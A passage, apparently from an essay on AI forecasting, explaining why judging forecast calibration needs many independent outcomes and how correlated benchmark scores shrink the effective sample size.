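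More outcomes would help if they were independent. An earlier example compared a normal distribution and a Student t with 3 degrees of freedom, both with quartiles of 50%, 60% and 70%. The normal has 9% of its probability outside the range from 35% to 85%, and the Student t has 15%. It would take about 170 independent outcomes to tell such distributions apart by counting how many fall in those outer regions, with a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the normal and an 80% chance of detecting the Student t.

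Forecasts about AI have produced far fewer than that. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks rise and fall together, perhaps because all of them reflect one underlying capability. If every pair of n outcomes has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as an average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, seven questions about one year are as informative as 2.5 independent questions, and adding more questions about that year could never raise that figure above 3.3. Forecasts that span many separate years would be more informative than extra benchmarks. But with only one independent set of outcomes a year, the evidence would take decades to accumulate, and the process that drives AI progress is unlikely to stay the same for that long.
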